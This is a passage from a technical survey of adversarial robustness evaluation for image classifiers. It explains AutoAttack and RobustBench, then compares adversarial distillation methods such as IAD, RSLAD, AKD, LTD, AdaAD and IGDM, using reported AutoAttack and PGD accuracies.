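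Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy under APGD and under the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4:

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit gap | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The better step sizes lowered the average by one to two points, while replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered it by more than four. So much of AutoAttack's advantage over ordinary PGD comes from the change of loss.

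### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy stops working when the softmax saturates, as it did in defensively distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner's logit gap avoids the softmax, but its size still depends on the size of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes this dependence by dividing the gap by another difference between logits:

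$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number or adding the same number to each doesn't change the result.

The example used earlier for defensive distillation had logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in an ordinary network and logits 100 times as large in a distilled one. If class A is correct, the two DLR values are

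$$\frac{3-5}{5-1} = -0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{300-500}{500-100} = -0.5$$

The other losses do change:

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 500, 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.15 | 0 |
| Logit gap | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying a network's logits by 100 changes neither the DLR loss nor its gradient with respect to the pixels. The enlarged logits that hid the weakness of defensive distillation therefore do not make DLR less effective.

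DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the image correctly and is positive when it misclassifies it. The denominator also makes the loss higher for images in which the runner-up is close to the correct class and the third class is well behind. This steers the attack towards raising one wrong logit instead of raising several part of the way.

Croce and Hein used a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues to show how much the scale of the logits can affect an attack. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. Carlini and Wagner had repaired JSMA the same way, by dividing a distilled network's logits by its temperature.

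AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the original one would cancel the numerator whenever the target is the class with the third-highest logit. In the example, class C has a logit of 1, so the original loss would be (1 − 5)/(5 − 1), which would stay at −1 and have no gradient. The new denominator is 5 − 0.5, which gives a loss of about −0.89 that can change with the image.

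The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, and on ImageNet they are nine of 999. AutoAttack originally used untargeted DLR and switched to the targeted version in August 2020, according to the project's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 networks, even though the untargeted one had five restarts. The largest difference was on a network by Kim and Wang, which had 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

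### FAB and Square Attack

PGD limits the size of the change and tries to maximize the loss. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) instead searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. It succeeds if that change is within the limit.

FAB treats the logits as linear near the current image. For a wrong class t, the estimated ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is then

$$d = \frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t\|_1}$$

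Suppose the two logits differ by 2 and the ℓ1 norm in the denominator is 80. Moving each pixel value by 0.025 in the right direction should then close the gap, which is within the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. This is only an estimate because the logits are not exactly linear. FAB therefore moves to the estimated boundary, pulls the result towards the original image, and repeats the calculation from the new point, keeping the closest adversarial example it finds. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it doesn't change the estimate.

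The original version of FAB computes gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much computation on datasets with many classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time. It tries nine classes and takes 100 steps for each.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square, runs the network on the result, and keeps the change if the loss has improved. The squares start large and shrink during the search. Each run of the network is one query, and the attack stops after 5,000. Unlike SPSA, Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient either, so a rough or discontinuous loss is less of an obstacle.

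### Combining the attacks

AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with targeted DLR, FAB and Square Attack, in that order. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, which saves time without changing which images count as robust.

The four attacks combined can be clearly stronger than any one of them alone. One of the networks trained with bilateral adversarial training kept 31.19% accuracy under FAB, the strongest individual attack against it, but 29.35% under all four. On nearly 2% of the images, FAB failed and another attack succeeded.

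The standard version suits networks that always give the same output for the same input. For randomised defences, Ecosyste.ms lists a separate version that uses only the two forms of APGD and averages 20 gradients at each step. Another version, AutoAttack+, needs more compute and adds untargeted attacks with five restarts.

### The re-test of 49 networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, mostly from major conferences. Of these networks, 43 were trained to resist ℓ∞ changes and six to resist ℓ2 changes. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the rest with the published code.

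AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of those. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack measured 52.84% and the original paper reported 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had used an attack that needed much more computation, with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

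Weak attacks may not fully explain every difference, because some papers had tested only part of the test set, and some published figures may belong to a different network trained with the same method. But robust accuracy almost always fell under AutoAttack, and the median drop was 3.9 points, which is more than the best ARD student's 3.5-point lead under PGD-20.

The results also changed the ranking of defences. Several defences with record reported robustness were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks all used some form of adversarial training. The top one, by Carmon and colleagues, was also trained on additional images and kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

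Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised networks. Accuracy was lower than published in all nine, and more than 10 points lower in seven. One network dropped from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%.

### Where single attacks fail

The following results show how differently the attacks can perform on the same network:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
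| Zhang (TRADES), CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The TRADES network shows the usual pattern for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The three gradient attacks give similar robust accuracies, and Square Attack is several points weaker because it doesn't use gradients.

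Atzmon and colleagues' network has 81.30% accuracy on clean images. The cross-entropy attack fooled it on fewer than two images in a hundred because the network's logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. DLR and FAB don't depend on the scale of the logits, and each reduced the network's accuracy to about 41%.

Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is unreliable for finding adversarial examples. FAB found none. Square Attack did best, as one would expect, because it doesn't use gradients.

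Square Attack was also the strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks, which suggests some masking even in networks that are genuinely robust.

Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack. On every network, it left accuracy less than 12 points above what the best attack left. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. Targeted DLR alone brought accuracy below the published figure on 45 networks, while APGD with cross-entropy did so on only 21.

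These results also help interpret papers that report only PGD, which normally uses cross-entropy. Switching from the cross-entropy attack to the full suite lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 2.2 for TRADES and 3.6 for a network by Rice and colleagues. For the four defences with softened labels, the drop was between 28 and 43 points. The drop for a student trained on soft labels could be anywhere in between, so one cannot estimate an AutoAttack score by subtracting a fixed amount from a PGD score.

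### Are all four attacks necessary?

*Less is more* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack in AutoAttack adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three networks with usable gradients, the two forms of APGD found almost every adversarial example. FAB and Square Attack together added at most two images, although they made the test more than four times as long on one of the networks. On a fourth network, which relied on obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate by about 10 points.

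Melis and colleagues question whether the additional attacks are worth the extra computation for networks that do not mask their gradients. But researchers usually run AutoAttack to find out whether a network masks its gradients, and the slow attacks help to answer this. For instance, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed, and treats this as consistent with the network not masking its gradients. This is useful evidence, though all four attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples.

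Certified networks allow a more direct check, because their true robust accuracy must lie between the proven lower bound and the accuracy measured under attack. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a small certified network with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%. Both networks were trained to make proofs possible, which may also make them easier to evaluate by attack, so AutoAttack's error could be larger on other networks.

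### No distilled networks in the 2020 study

Croce and Hein did not test any form of distillation, so their results neither confirm nor refute the robustness reported for ARD and similar methods.

The tested defence most similar to IGAM was a gradient-based method by Chan and colleagues, three of whom also developed IGAM. Unlike IGAM, it has no robust teacher and trains the input gradients to resemble natural images. Its published robust accuracy was 15.5%, but a network that Croce and Hein retrained with the released code had only 0.26% under AutoAttack. Making gradients look like those of a robust network evidently did not make this network robust. IGAM's students may have done better because they had a robust teacher, but this result is a reason to distrust their PGD scores.

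Carmon and colleagues' leading network also learned from another network's outputs, because an ordinary classifier had labelled its additional images. But the labels were only the predicted classes, without the probabilities that distillation uses.

AutoAttack is well suited to distilled students. Distillation changes how a network trains, but the finished student is usually an ordinary deterministic classifier with no added preprocessing, so AutoAttack can run on it without modification.

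### RobustBench

In October 2020, AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. RobustBench limits changes to an image to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- They always give the same output for the same image.
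- They do not run an optimisation loop when classifying an image.

These conditions exclude the main designs behind the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences need attacks designed for each one, so a standard test could greatly overestimate their robustness. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if a reliable standard test becomes available.

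A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the RobustBench team tests independently. The team can temporarily list a result without the network, but marks it as unverified. The leaderboard shows which networks used extra training data, since this gives them a clear advantage.

If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, AutoAttack also warns that its result may be unreliable. Xiao and colleagues' network prompted this rule. Square Attack had lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 points, and running the attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the final figure from 18.50% to 7.40%. The warning appears only when Square Attack succeeds, so it can't detect a defence that defeats all four attacks.

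RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy any known attack has achieved. It describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites other researchers to submit stronger results, partly to discourage defences that fit AutoAttack too closely.

Papers soon began to report AutoAttack results themselves. In the project's list for CIFAR-10, most figures published in late 2020 are within 0.1 points of the re-tested ones. The large differences come mainly from earlier papers, such as one from March 2020 whose reported 71.22% fell to 1.35% when re-tested.

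Croce and colleagues also found that most of the ℓ∞-robust networks they collected are underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their probabilities imply. The average calibration error, which measures this mismatch, was 21% for the robust networks and 4% for an ordinary one. A robust teacher's labels are thus already fairly soft at temperature 1, which may explain why raising the temperature to 30 improved an ARD student by less than a point.

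### The leaderboard in 2026

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has grown from 63 entries to 98 robust networks, plus an ordinary one for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that all 98 date from 2018 to 2024, so the list is of little use for judging newer methods.

| Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
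| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Low-temperature distillation, Wide ResNet-34-20 | 86.03% | 57.71% | 57.71% |
| Low-temperature distillation, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 85.21% | 56.94% | 56.94% |
| TRADES, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| PGD adversarial training, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

Which network ranks first depends on the attack used. Bunzel calls MeanSparse, a modification added to a trained network, the most robust because it has the highest AutoAttack score. RobustBench ranks it second because a version of APGD fitted to the defence lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the fitted attack.

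Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same architecture, and the robust ones were 7.9 points less accurate on average.

The leaderboard's top-ranked networks are much larger than a typical student and train on millions of additional images, so their rankings are a poor guide to the value of distillation. Only two entries have distillation in their titles. Both use low-temperature distillation, and they rank 41st and 51st. Neither used extra data, and the smaller network scores 3.9 points above TRADES on the same architecture.

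## 2021–2024: distillation methods measured with AutoAttack

The original tests of ARD used only attacks that follow the student's gradients. From 2021 on, papers on adversarial distillation usually reported AutoAttack results too, so readers can check whether a method that leads under PGD also leads under AutoAttack. Each of these papers also changed ARD.

In the formulas below, S(x) and T(x) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for a clean image x with correct label y, and x′ is the attacked image. With its usual settings, ARD searches for the x′ that maximises the student's cross-entropy loss on y, then trains the student to minimise KL(S(x′), T(x)).

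### IAD: a second target where the teacher fails

A robust teacher learned to resist attacks on itself, but in distillation the attacks target the student. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that the teacher classifies fewer and fewer of these images correctly as the student becomes more robust and the attacks on it get harder. Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), gives the student its own output on the clean image as a second target:

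$$\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)) + \left(1 - T_y(x')^{\beta}\right)\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), S(x))$$

T_y(x′) is the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class on the attacked image. The added term is the one TRADES uses, and its weight grows as this probability falls. With β = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the weight is about 0.07 when the probability is 50% and 0.37 when it is 1%.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as partially trusting the teacher, but the teacher's term keeps its full weight. When they reduced that weight on images where the teacher failed, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.14% to 51.77%.

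Their students and teachers had the same architecture, so a larger teacher can't explain the gains. With a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES as the teacher, the CIFAR-10 results were:

| ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (the teacher) | 52.98% | 49.47% |
| ARD | 53.38% | 49.92% |
| IAD | 53.84% | 50.17% |

Both leads survived AutoAttack, but each was less than one percentage point. With a teacher trained with PGD adversarial training, IAD reached 48.66% accuracy, more than the teacher's 46.70% but no better than TRADES.

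Other results in the same paper show that PGD can be misleading for this kind of loss. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the weight of the added term at 2, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.14% to 55.64%, but accuracy under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss barely changed, from 50.74% to 50.72%, and clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Raising β from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD-20 by more than a point, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 48.3% and 48.7% with no clear trend.

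### RSLAD: the teacher's labels in every term

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, argued that the outputs of a robust network are better training targets than the correct labels. ARD still uses the correct labels to guide its attack. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), removes them completely. Its loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$$

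and its attack maximises KL(S(x′), T(x)). The attack therefore raises the same quantity that training lowers, whereas in ARD the two differ. Zi and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 and got the best results when the attacked images had five times the weight of the clean ones.

They compared five training methods on CIFAR-10. The teacher was a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, which had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. They ran PGD-20 with two groups of settings, one from the work of Mądry and colleagues and one from the TRADES paper. The results for ResNet-18, at each method's best checkpoint, were:

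| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 (Mądry) | PGD-20 (TRADES) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.38% | 49.11% | 51.11% | 45.83% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 52.66% | 53.68% | 49.23% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 52.05% | 54.20% | 49.19% |
| IAD | 83.24% | 52.21% | 54.18% | 49.10% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 54.24% | 55.94% | 51.49% |

ARD led TRADES by 0.52 points under PGD with the TRADES settings but trailed it by 0.61 under PGD with the Mądry settings. Under AutoAttack, ARD trailed by 0.04 points, or four images out of 10,000, and IAD's lead of 0.50 points also disappeared. ARD had two points more clean accuracy than TRADES, so the teacher improved this student's clean accuracy but not its robustness.

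Under AutoAttack, ARD beat PGD adversarial training by 3.36 points. TRADES, which uses no teacher, beat that baseline by almost the same margin, so comparing ARD with PGD adversarial training alone would not have shown that a similar gain was possible without distillation.

RSLAD was 2.26 points more accurate than TRADES under both PGD with the TRADES settings and AutoAttack. It was also 1.45 points more accurate on clean images, so it did not trade clean accuracy for robustness.

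The distilled students did better with MobileNetV2, the smaller network:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 (TRADES) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.48% | 51.74% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 80.57% | 52.36% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 83.20% | 52.87% | 48.34% |
| IAD | 81.91% | 53.23% | 48.40% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 54.78% | 50.17% |

Here ARD's lead over TRADES grew from 0.51 points under PGD to 1.17 under AutoAttack, and RSLAD's grew from 2.42 to 3.00, because the TRADES network lost more accuracy than the students did. A stronger attack therefore does not always shrink a distilled student's lead.

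On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained by RSLAD with a larger teacher reached 26.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 23.94% for TRADES. A MobileNetV2 trained by RSLAD reached 26.12%, compared with 24.71% for the best MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher. That network used PGD adversarial training, which scored slightly below TRADES under the PGD attack but above it under AutoAttack.

Zi and colleagues also looked for gradient masking. The RSLAD ResNet-18 kept 57.90% accuracy under Square Attack and 64.11% under PGD examples transferred from another robust network. Both figures are higher than its accuracy under white-box PGD, as expected if the student's gradients are usable.

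### Which part of RSLAD helps

RSLAD changes both the attack and the training loss. Zi and colleagues tested each change separately on ResNet-18, training ARD for 300 epochs like RSLAD:

| Attack | Training loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 49.70% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 50.35% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 51.49% |

The changes added 0.65 and 0.24 points separately and 1.79 together. Only the full method uses one consistent target throughout, which may be why the combination works better. Each version was run only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

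RSLAD improved robustness even without a larger teacher. When the teacher was also a ResNet-18, trained with TRADES, the student reached 50.75% under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 49.23%. That improvement was about two thirds of RSLAD's gain over TRADES with a larger teacher. Zi and colleagues suggested that one round of adversarial training leaves a small network less robust than it could be, and that a second round with the first network as teacher recovers some of the difference.

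### Must the soft labels come from a robust network?

RSLAD's advantage might have come from soft labels in general, so Zi and colleagues replaced the teacher's labels, first with smoothed labels and then with the soft labels of an ordinarily trained teacher. The student was again a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Labels used in RSLAD | Clean | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
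|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| From an ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| From a robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

The ordinary teacher's labels produced a student less robust than PGD adversarial training with the correct labels, which had 45.83%. Zi and colleagues concluded that neither these labels nor smoothed labels improve robustness. That is too strong for smoothed labels, which beat PGD adversarial training by two points at the best checkpoint, though they did not beat TRADES. But the student trained on smoothed labels lost four points by the end of training, while the robust teacher's student lost almost nothing, so soft labels alone do not explain RSLAD's resistance to robust overfitting.

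Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, found a similar pattern with a simpler method, adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD). It mixes the teacher's output on the attacked image with the correct label, and trains the student on the mixture:

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(\alpha T(x') + (1-\alpha)\,y,\; S(x')\right)$$

The correct label is there to compensate for the teacher's mistakes. The ideal mixture depends on the teacher: a robust one deserves a high α, while an ordinary one needs more of the correct label to avoid passing on its own weakness. All the networks in these tests were ResNet-18s:

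| Teacher | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD adversarial training) | 84.22% | 46.99% | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary | 86.28% | 44.63% | 62.09% | 19.56% |
| Robust | 82.70% | 47.66% | 56.87% | 24.61% |

An ordinary teacher improved clean accuracy, and a robust one improved robustness. On CIFAR-10 the robust teacher added only 0.67 points, or about one point with an ensemble of four teachers. The gain on CIFAR-100 was nearly five points, but over a weak baseline. Zi and colleagues measured 23.94% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. In *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues got about 25% without a teacher from both TRADES and PGD adversarial training. The AKD student's 24.61% is only 0.67 points above Zi and colleagues' result and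 slightly below both of Huang and colleagues'.

AKD's best evidence came from a larger network, a Wide ResNet-28. Maroto and colleagues trained it with a strong recipe that included artificially generated images, then used it to teach another network of the same architecture on the same kind of data. Accuracy rose from 61.60% to 63.19% under PGD-20 and from 58.18% to 61.23% under AutoAttack. Both networks had the generated images, so the images do not explain the three-point gain under AutoAttack.

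### LTD: an ordinary teacher at low temperature

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, did get more robust students from an ordinary teacher. Their starting point was that many photographs are ambiguous, so a label that gives one class 100% is often wrong. Low-temperature distillation (LTD) is TRADES with the correct label replaced by the soft label of an ordinary teacher at temperature τ:

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(T^{\tau}(x), S(x)\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), S(x))$$

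The student copies the teacher only on clean images, and the second loss term makes it robust. The tests by Zi and by Maroto also used the teacher's labels as targets for attacked images, where an ordinary teacher's labels aren't useful. This probably explains why the results differ.

For a Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, LTD raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 53.08% to 55.09%. Chen and Lee also combined LTD with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to both its weights and the image. With this combination, the gain from LTD was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 56.17% to 56.90%, and larger on CIFAR-100, from 28.86% to 31.13%. On ImageNet, a Wide ResNet-50-2 trained with LTD reached 42.08%, while the best published network of that architecture in their comparison reached 38.14%.

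Chen and Lee took most of their baselines from RobustBench instead of retraining them, and their test of different temperatures suggests that this matters:

| Teacher's temperature | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (published TRADES network) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
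| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is so confident that its soft labels at temperature 1 are almost the same as the correct labels. Yet the student at temperature 1 already scored 1.3 points above TRADES. Other training settings may explain much of that difference, which would leave about 0.7 points for the softer labels.

### Gradient masking in LTD

Chen and Lee attribute the failure of defensive distillation to enlarged logits, as Carlini and Wagner had. LTD raises the temperature only for the teacher's labels and leaves the student's temperature unchanged, which Chen and Lee argue prevents gradient masking. They call LTD the first method to deal with the problem effectively, although ARD had already avoided enlarged logits. The current version of the paper, revised in November 2025, has "Gradient Masking-free" in its title.

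Chen and Lee's table shows that their method avoids gradient masking only at low temperatures. With a teacher temperature of 15, the student resisted nearly every attack during training, but AutoAttack fooled it on every test image. Chen and Lee attribute this to gradient masking and compare it to defensive distillation, which changed the size of the logits.

The cause can't be the same, however, because a student running at temperature 1 needs logits about 15 times smaller than the teacher's to match labels softened at a temperature of 15. The student may have failed to become robust because the TRADES term has little effect when the outputs are nearly uniform. Suppose the student gives the predicted class 90% and divides the rest evenly among nine others. If an attack swaps the predicted class with another, the KL divergence is about 3.9. If the predicted class has only 20%, the same swap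 gives a divergence of about 0.09, which adds little to the training loss. This would not explain why the attack used in training failed to reveal the weakness.

LTD shows no such sign of masking at the recommended temperature of 5. The 55.09% robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, and later groups used LTD networks as robust teachers.

### AdaAD: the teacher takes part in the attack

ARD and RSLAD give the student one fixed target for every permitted change to an image. According to Huang and colleagues, this makes the student too smooth, because even a robust teacher's output varies somewhat around an image. In their method, adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), the attack looks for the point where student and teacher disagree most, and training reduces the disagreement at that point:

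$$\min_S \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(S(x+\delta), T(x+\delta)\right)$$

AdaAD's attack needs gradients through the teacher as well as the student. Zi and colleagues had tried a version of RSLAD that also used the teacher's output on attacked images in both the attack and the loss, but it scored only 49.83% under AutoAttack. The gradients through the teacher may explain the difference. When Lee and colleagues left the teacher out of AdaAD's attack, a CIFAR-100 student's score fell from 28.06% to 25.62%, but training became almost five times faster.

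Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with an LTD Wide ResNet-34-20 as the teacher. AdaIAD is a combination of AdaAD and IAD:

| Training method | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lead over TRADES, PGD-10 | Lead over TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.18% | 49.21% | – | – |
| ARD | 53.11% | 48.07% | −0.07 | −1.14 |
| RSLAD | 53.46% | 48.66% | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| AKD | 54.16% | 49.26% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
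| IAD | 54.92% | 49.85% | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| AdaAD | 56.40% | 51.37% | 3.22 | 2.16 |
| AdaIAD | 58.34% | 52.96% | 5.16 | 3.75 |

Every student did worse relative to TRADES under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. AdaAD kept about two thirds of its lead, AKD lost its lead, and RSLAD fell behind TRADES. AdaAD was also 2.6 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images.

The gain was smaller when the teacher was no larger than the student. When Huang and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to teach another ResNet-18, AdaAD reached 49.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and AdaIAD reached 50.19%, at most one point above TRADES.

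AdaAD scored highest when Huang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 32/255. AutoAttack accuracy rose to 54.23%, five points above TRADES, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The training attack maximizes disagreement between student and teacher rather than misclassification, so the points it finds need not be very adversarial, and the student can learn from a larger region around each image. Raising the limit to 32/255 pushed every other method they tested below 40% under AutoAttack. With a less robust teacher, the larger limit produced an AdaAD student with 52.86% AutoAttack accuracy, slightly more than the teacher's 51.79%.

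### IGDM: matching gradients through differences in output

The indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM) is an extra term that Lee and colleagues add to the loss of an existing method. It relies on the fact that robust networks are close to linear around an image. If f is a network's output and δ a small change,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\delta$$

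The difference on the left is easy to compute and shows how steeply the output changes in the direction δ. IGDM penalises a mismatch between the student's difference and the teacher's:

$$L_{\mathrm{IGDM}} = D\left(S(x+\delta) - S(x-\delta),\; T(x+\delta) - T(x-\delta)\right)$$

Here D measures distance, and δ is the change that the training attack has just found. Each comparison covers only one direction, but δ keeps changing during training, so the full gradients become more alike over time. To check the linear approximation, Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to images. For three robust teachers, the approximation missed less than 2% of the total output.

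With an LTD Wide ResNet-34-10 as the teacher, IGDM improved the AutoAttack accuracy of every method they tried on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

| Method | Without IGDM | With IGDM |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 41.12% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | 47.09% | 48.83% |
| ARD | 49.49% | 50.20% |
| IAD | 50.09% | 51.09% |
| AKD | 48.04% | 50.87% |
| RSLAD | 52.13% | 53.10% |
| AdaAD | 52.79% | 54.02% |

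The measured benefit was often larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. Adding IGDM to TRADES raised accuracy by 5.5 points under PGD-20 but by only 1.7 under AutoAttack. For AdaAD, however, the gain was slightly larger under AutoAttack, at 1.2 points compared with 0.8 under PGD-20.

Distillation's advantage over TRADES varied on other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, ARD reached 19.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and AdaAD 20.60%, compared with 14.89% for TRADES. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, TRADES reached 50.74% and beat ARD, IAD, AKD and RSLAD. AdaAD beat TRADES by two points, and the best network, at 54.15%, used TRADES with IGDM.

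### How much depends on the baseline

Four of these papers trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and measured it with AutoAttack. Their teachers differed, but PGD adversarial training and TRADES do not use a teacher, so those rows should agree:

| Training method | IAD paper | RSLAD paper | AdaAD paper | IGDM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 46.70% | 45.83% | 47.69% | 41.12% |
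| TRADES | 49.47% | 49.23% | 49.21% | 47.09% |
| ARD | 49.92% | 49.19% | 48.07% | 49.49% |
| IAD | 50.17% | 49.10% | 49.85% | 50.09% |
| RSLAD | – | 51.49% | 48.66% | 52.13% |
| AdaAD | – | – | 51.37% | 52.79% |

Three papers report accuracy between 49.2% and 49.5% for TRADES under AutoAttack. The IGDM paper reports a figure more than two points lower, and it is the only one of the four in which ARD clearly beats TRADES. AdaAD with IGDM beats TRADES by 6.9 points in that paper. Using the other three papers' figures for TRADES reduces the gain to about 4.7 points, which is still substantial.

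Robust overfitting is a likely reason for the low baselines. Lee and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they tested, but their 41.12% for PGD adversarial training is close to the 40.99% that Zi and colleagues measured at the end of a long training run.

RSLAD's figures vary for other reasons. Huang and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs instead of 300, left out its loss term for clean images, and used a different teacher. Any of these changes might explain why RSLAD no longer outperformed TRADES.

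### Longer training and the choice of checkpoint

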